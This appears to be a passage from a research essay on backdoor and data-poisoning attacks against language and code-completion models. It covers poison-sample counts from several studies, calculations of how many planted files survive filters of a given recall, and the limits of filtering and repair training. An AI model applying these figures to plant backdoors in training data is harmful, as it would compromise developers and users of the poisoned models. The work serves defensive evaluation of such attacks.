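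A filter that misses some poisoned examples can still be enough to remove a backdoor, at least if the attack was weak to begin with. In Tran and colleagues' weakest attack on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, the filter missed nearly a quarter of the poisoned images, but retraining still removed the backdoor.

### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more training text, and the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

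Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by an artificial trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, m, and a filter has recall r, the attacker has to plant about m/(1 − r) documents to get m past the filter. An attacker who needs 250 would need to plant 625 against a filter with 60% recall, 1,250 against one with 80%, and 25,000 against one with 99%. The filter with 60% recall would stop an attacker who planted exactly 250, since only about 100 would remain.

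On this reasoning, a partial filter means the attacker must plant more files, but it doesn't rule out the attack. How much that helps depends on what limits the attacker. In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting any document into a particular training set. Someone who can publish code that developers collect automatically may not find it much harder to plant 1,250 files than 250.

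The figure of 250 may not apply to vulnerable code, because the backdoor in this study produced only gibberish. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviors such as backdoored code, which earlier work found harder to achieve.

One reason for doubt applies when the trigger is an ordinary coding context, such as choosing an encryption mode. A larger collection of public code contains more clean files that set an encryption mode, and most of them set a safe one, which directly contradicts what the attacker wants the model to learn. An artificial trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean text gives the model almost no such counterexamples.

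Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments don't settle this question either. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack, but most of the added samples were harmless requests. The clean samples most similar to the poisoned ones were refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. The researchers always used equal numbers of these refusals and poisoned samples, so they didn't test whether the attack survives when the refusals outnumber the poison.

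Aghakhani and colleagues' results are some evidence that the pattern extends to code, because their triggers were ordinary coding contexts. But by the earlier estimate, their corpus of 240,000 files would have contained fewer than 90 that sent files safely, against 160 poisoned ones. Safe examples may have been more common in their attack on the loading of YAML files, a common format for settings. By the same kind of estimate, about 280 of the 80,000 files used the safe loading function. These would have outnumbered the poisoned files, yet the attack was one of the most successful.

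### Results on code from 2026

No 2026 study discussed here repeats the 250-document experiment with vulnerable code and a range of model sizes. The CodeTracer tests suggest that well under 250 poisoned files can be enough, at least when an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data of a small model.

*Poison with Style* suggests that the number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs can also be much larger. The trigger was the formatting style of the developer's code, and the training set for each vulnerability contained roughly 7,000 to 16,000 poisoned samples and an equal number of clean counterparts. When the researchers mixed such a set with more than 100,000 ordinary scripts, the model behaved much like the original, which they attribute to the imbalance between poisoned and clean samples.

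About a fifth of those ordinary scripts had the same formatting style as the trigger, so the training data included about 20,000 clean scripts in that style. This may be why adding clean data weakened the attack here but not in the gibberish experiments. The attack did work when the researchers trained the model on the poisoned set separately, but an attacker who can only plant files in public code can't control the order of training.

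*Poison with Style* therefore doesn't show that a few surviving files would preserve a backdoor with a common trigger. The number of files an attacker needs probably depends on how distinctive the trigger is, how many clean files contain it, and the size of the corpus.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) tested systems that look up code examples before writing an answer. The attack succeeded more often as the number of planted snippets rose from 1 to 100, though 100 snippets were still only 0.45% of the collection. But these systems can copy directly from a planted snippet, so the result is weak evidence of how many poisoned training files it takes to backdoor a completion model.

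### Filtering more than once

To catch the poisoned files that the filter missed, a developer could retrain on the filtered data and run the filter again. The benefit would depend heavily on the false positive rate. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same in every round, three rounds would change the example corpus as follows.

| Rates in each round | Poisoned files left after three rounds | Clean files left |
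|---|---|---|
| 45% false positives, 75% recall | 2 or 3 | 13,300 |
| 0.5% false positives, 80% recall | 1 | 78,600 |

With the lower false positive rate, repeated filtering looks like an excellent defense. With the higher one, it discards five-sixths of the clean data.

Later rounds would probably be less effective than this calculation assumes, because the poisoned files that survive the first round are the ones hardest for the filter to detect. They are also rarer, and by the covariance formula for pooled data, reducing the poisoned share from 0.2% to 0.04% makes its contribution to the variance about five times smaller if the distance between the poisoned and clean groups stays the same. Removing near-copies would also remove much of the repetition that the filter seems to detect. But the first round might also remove ordinary outliers that had hidden the poison, making it easier to find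 in the second. None of the tests of spectral signatures or activation clustering on completion models included a second round.

The developer also wouldn't know when to stop, because the spectral filter removes a fixed share of the data in every round and testing for the backdoor requires knowing the trigger. Each round requires another training run, so the developer of a large model might have to filter the data with a smaller model and hope that it flags the same files the large one would.

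Another option is to try to remove the backdoor by training the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The code-style backdoor was more persistent. In a seven-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts reduced its success rate, which varied by vulnerability, from 72–98% to 60–98%.

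Fine-pruning has also had mixed results on CodeGen. Rubel and colleagues removed the 4% of neurons that were least active on clean code, then trained the model on three gigabytes of known-clean code. With the trigger in the prompt, the share of completions using ECB fell from 57% to 7%, about the same as without the trigger. Aghakhani and colleagues had only 10,000 clean files for their repair. After ten epochs, their plain attack on file-sending code still worked on 55% of prompts, down from 80%.

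They then repeated the repair with ten poisoned files added to the 10,000 clean ones. After three epochs, the attack still worked on 80% of prompts, compared with 70% when all the repair files were clean. After ten epochs, it worked on 65%. The repair set in this test was 0.1% poisoned, about the same as the example corpus after one round of filtering at the GPT-2 rates. A developer who used that filtered corpus as clean data could therefore lose much of the repair's benefit.

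### Measuring what remains

A fair test of a filter should report the attack success rate after retraining on the filtered data. Recall is not enough because it doesn't account for the initial number of poisoned files. Studies of spectral signatures and activation clustering on completion models measured recall in detail, but none reports attack success after retraining.

The result also needs a comparison with a model trained on the same corpus with all the poison removed. Before any poisoning, Aghakhani and colleagues' base model suggested the unsafe way to send files at least once in ten attempts on 12.5% of prompts, so a filter could remove the entire backdoor and still leave a similar rate. Another useful comparison is a model retrained with the same number of files removed at random, since some of the improvement might come from having less poison in a smaller corpus.

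An attack's measured success also depends on how researchers count it. In Rubel and colleagues' attack on file access, at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, 13% of all completions were insecure, but 35% of prompts produced at least one insecure completion in ten attempts. The 13% figure is more relevant to an editor that shows one suggestion, and the 35% figure to one that shows several.

Researchers should report these results after removing, for example, 1%, 5% and 10% of the corpus, and state how many poisoned files remain each time. They should also measure how often the model suggests safe code in the targeted context without the trigger. Otherwise, a filter could appear successful because it removed so many relevant files that the model no longer suggests either the attacker's code or the safe alternative.
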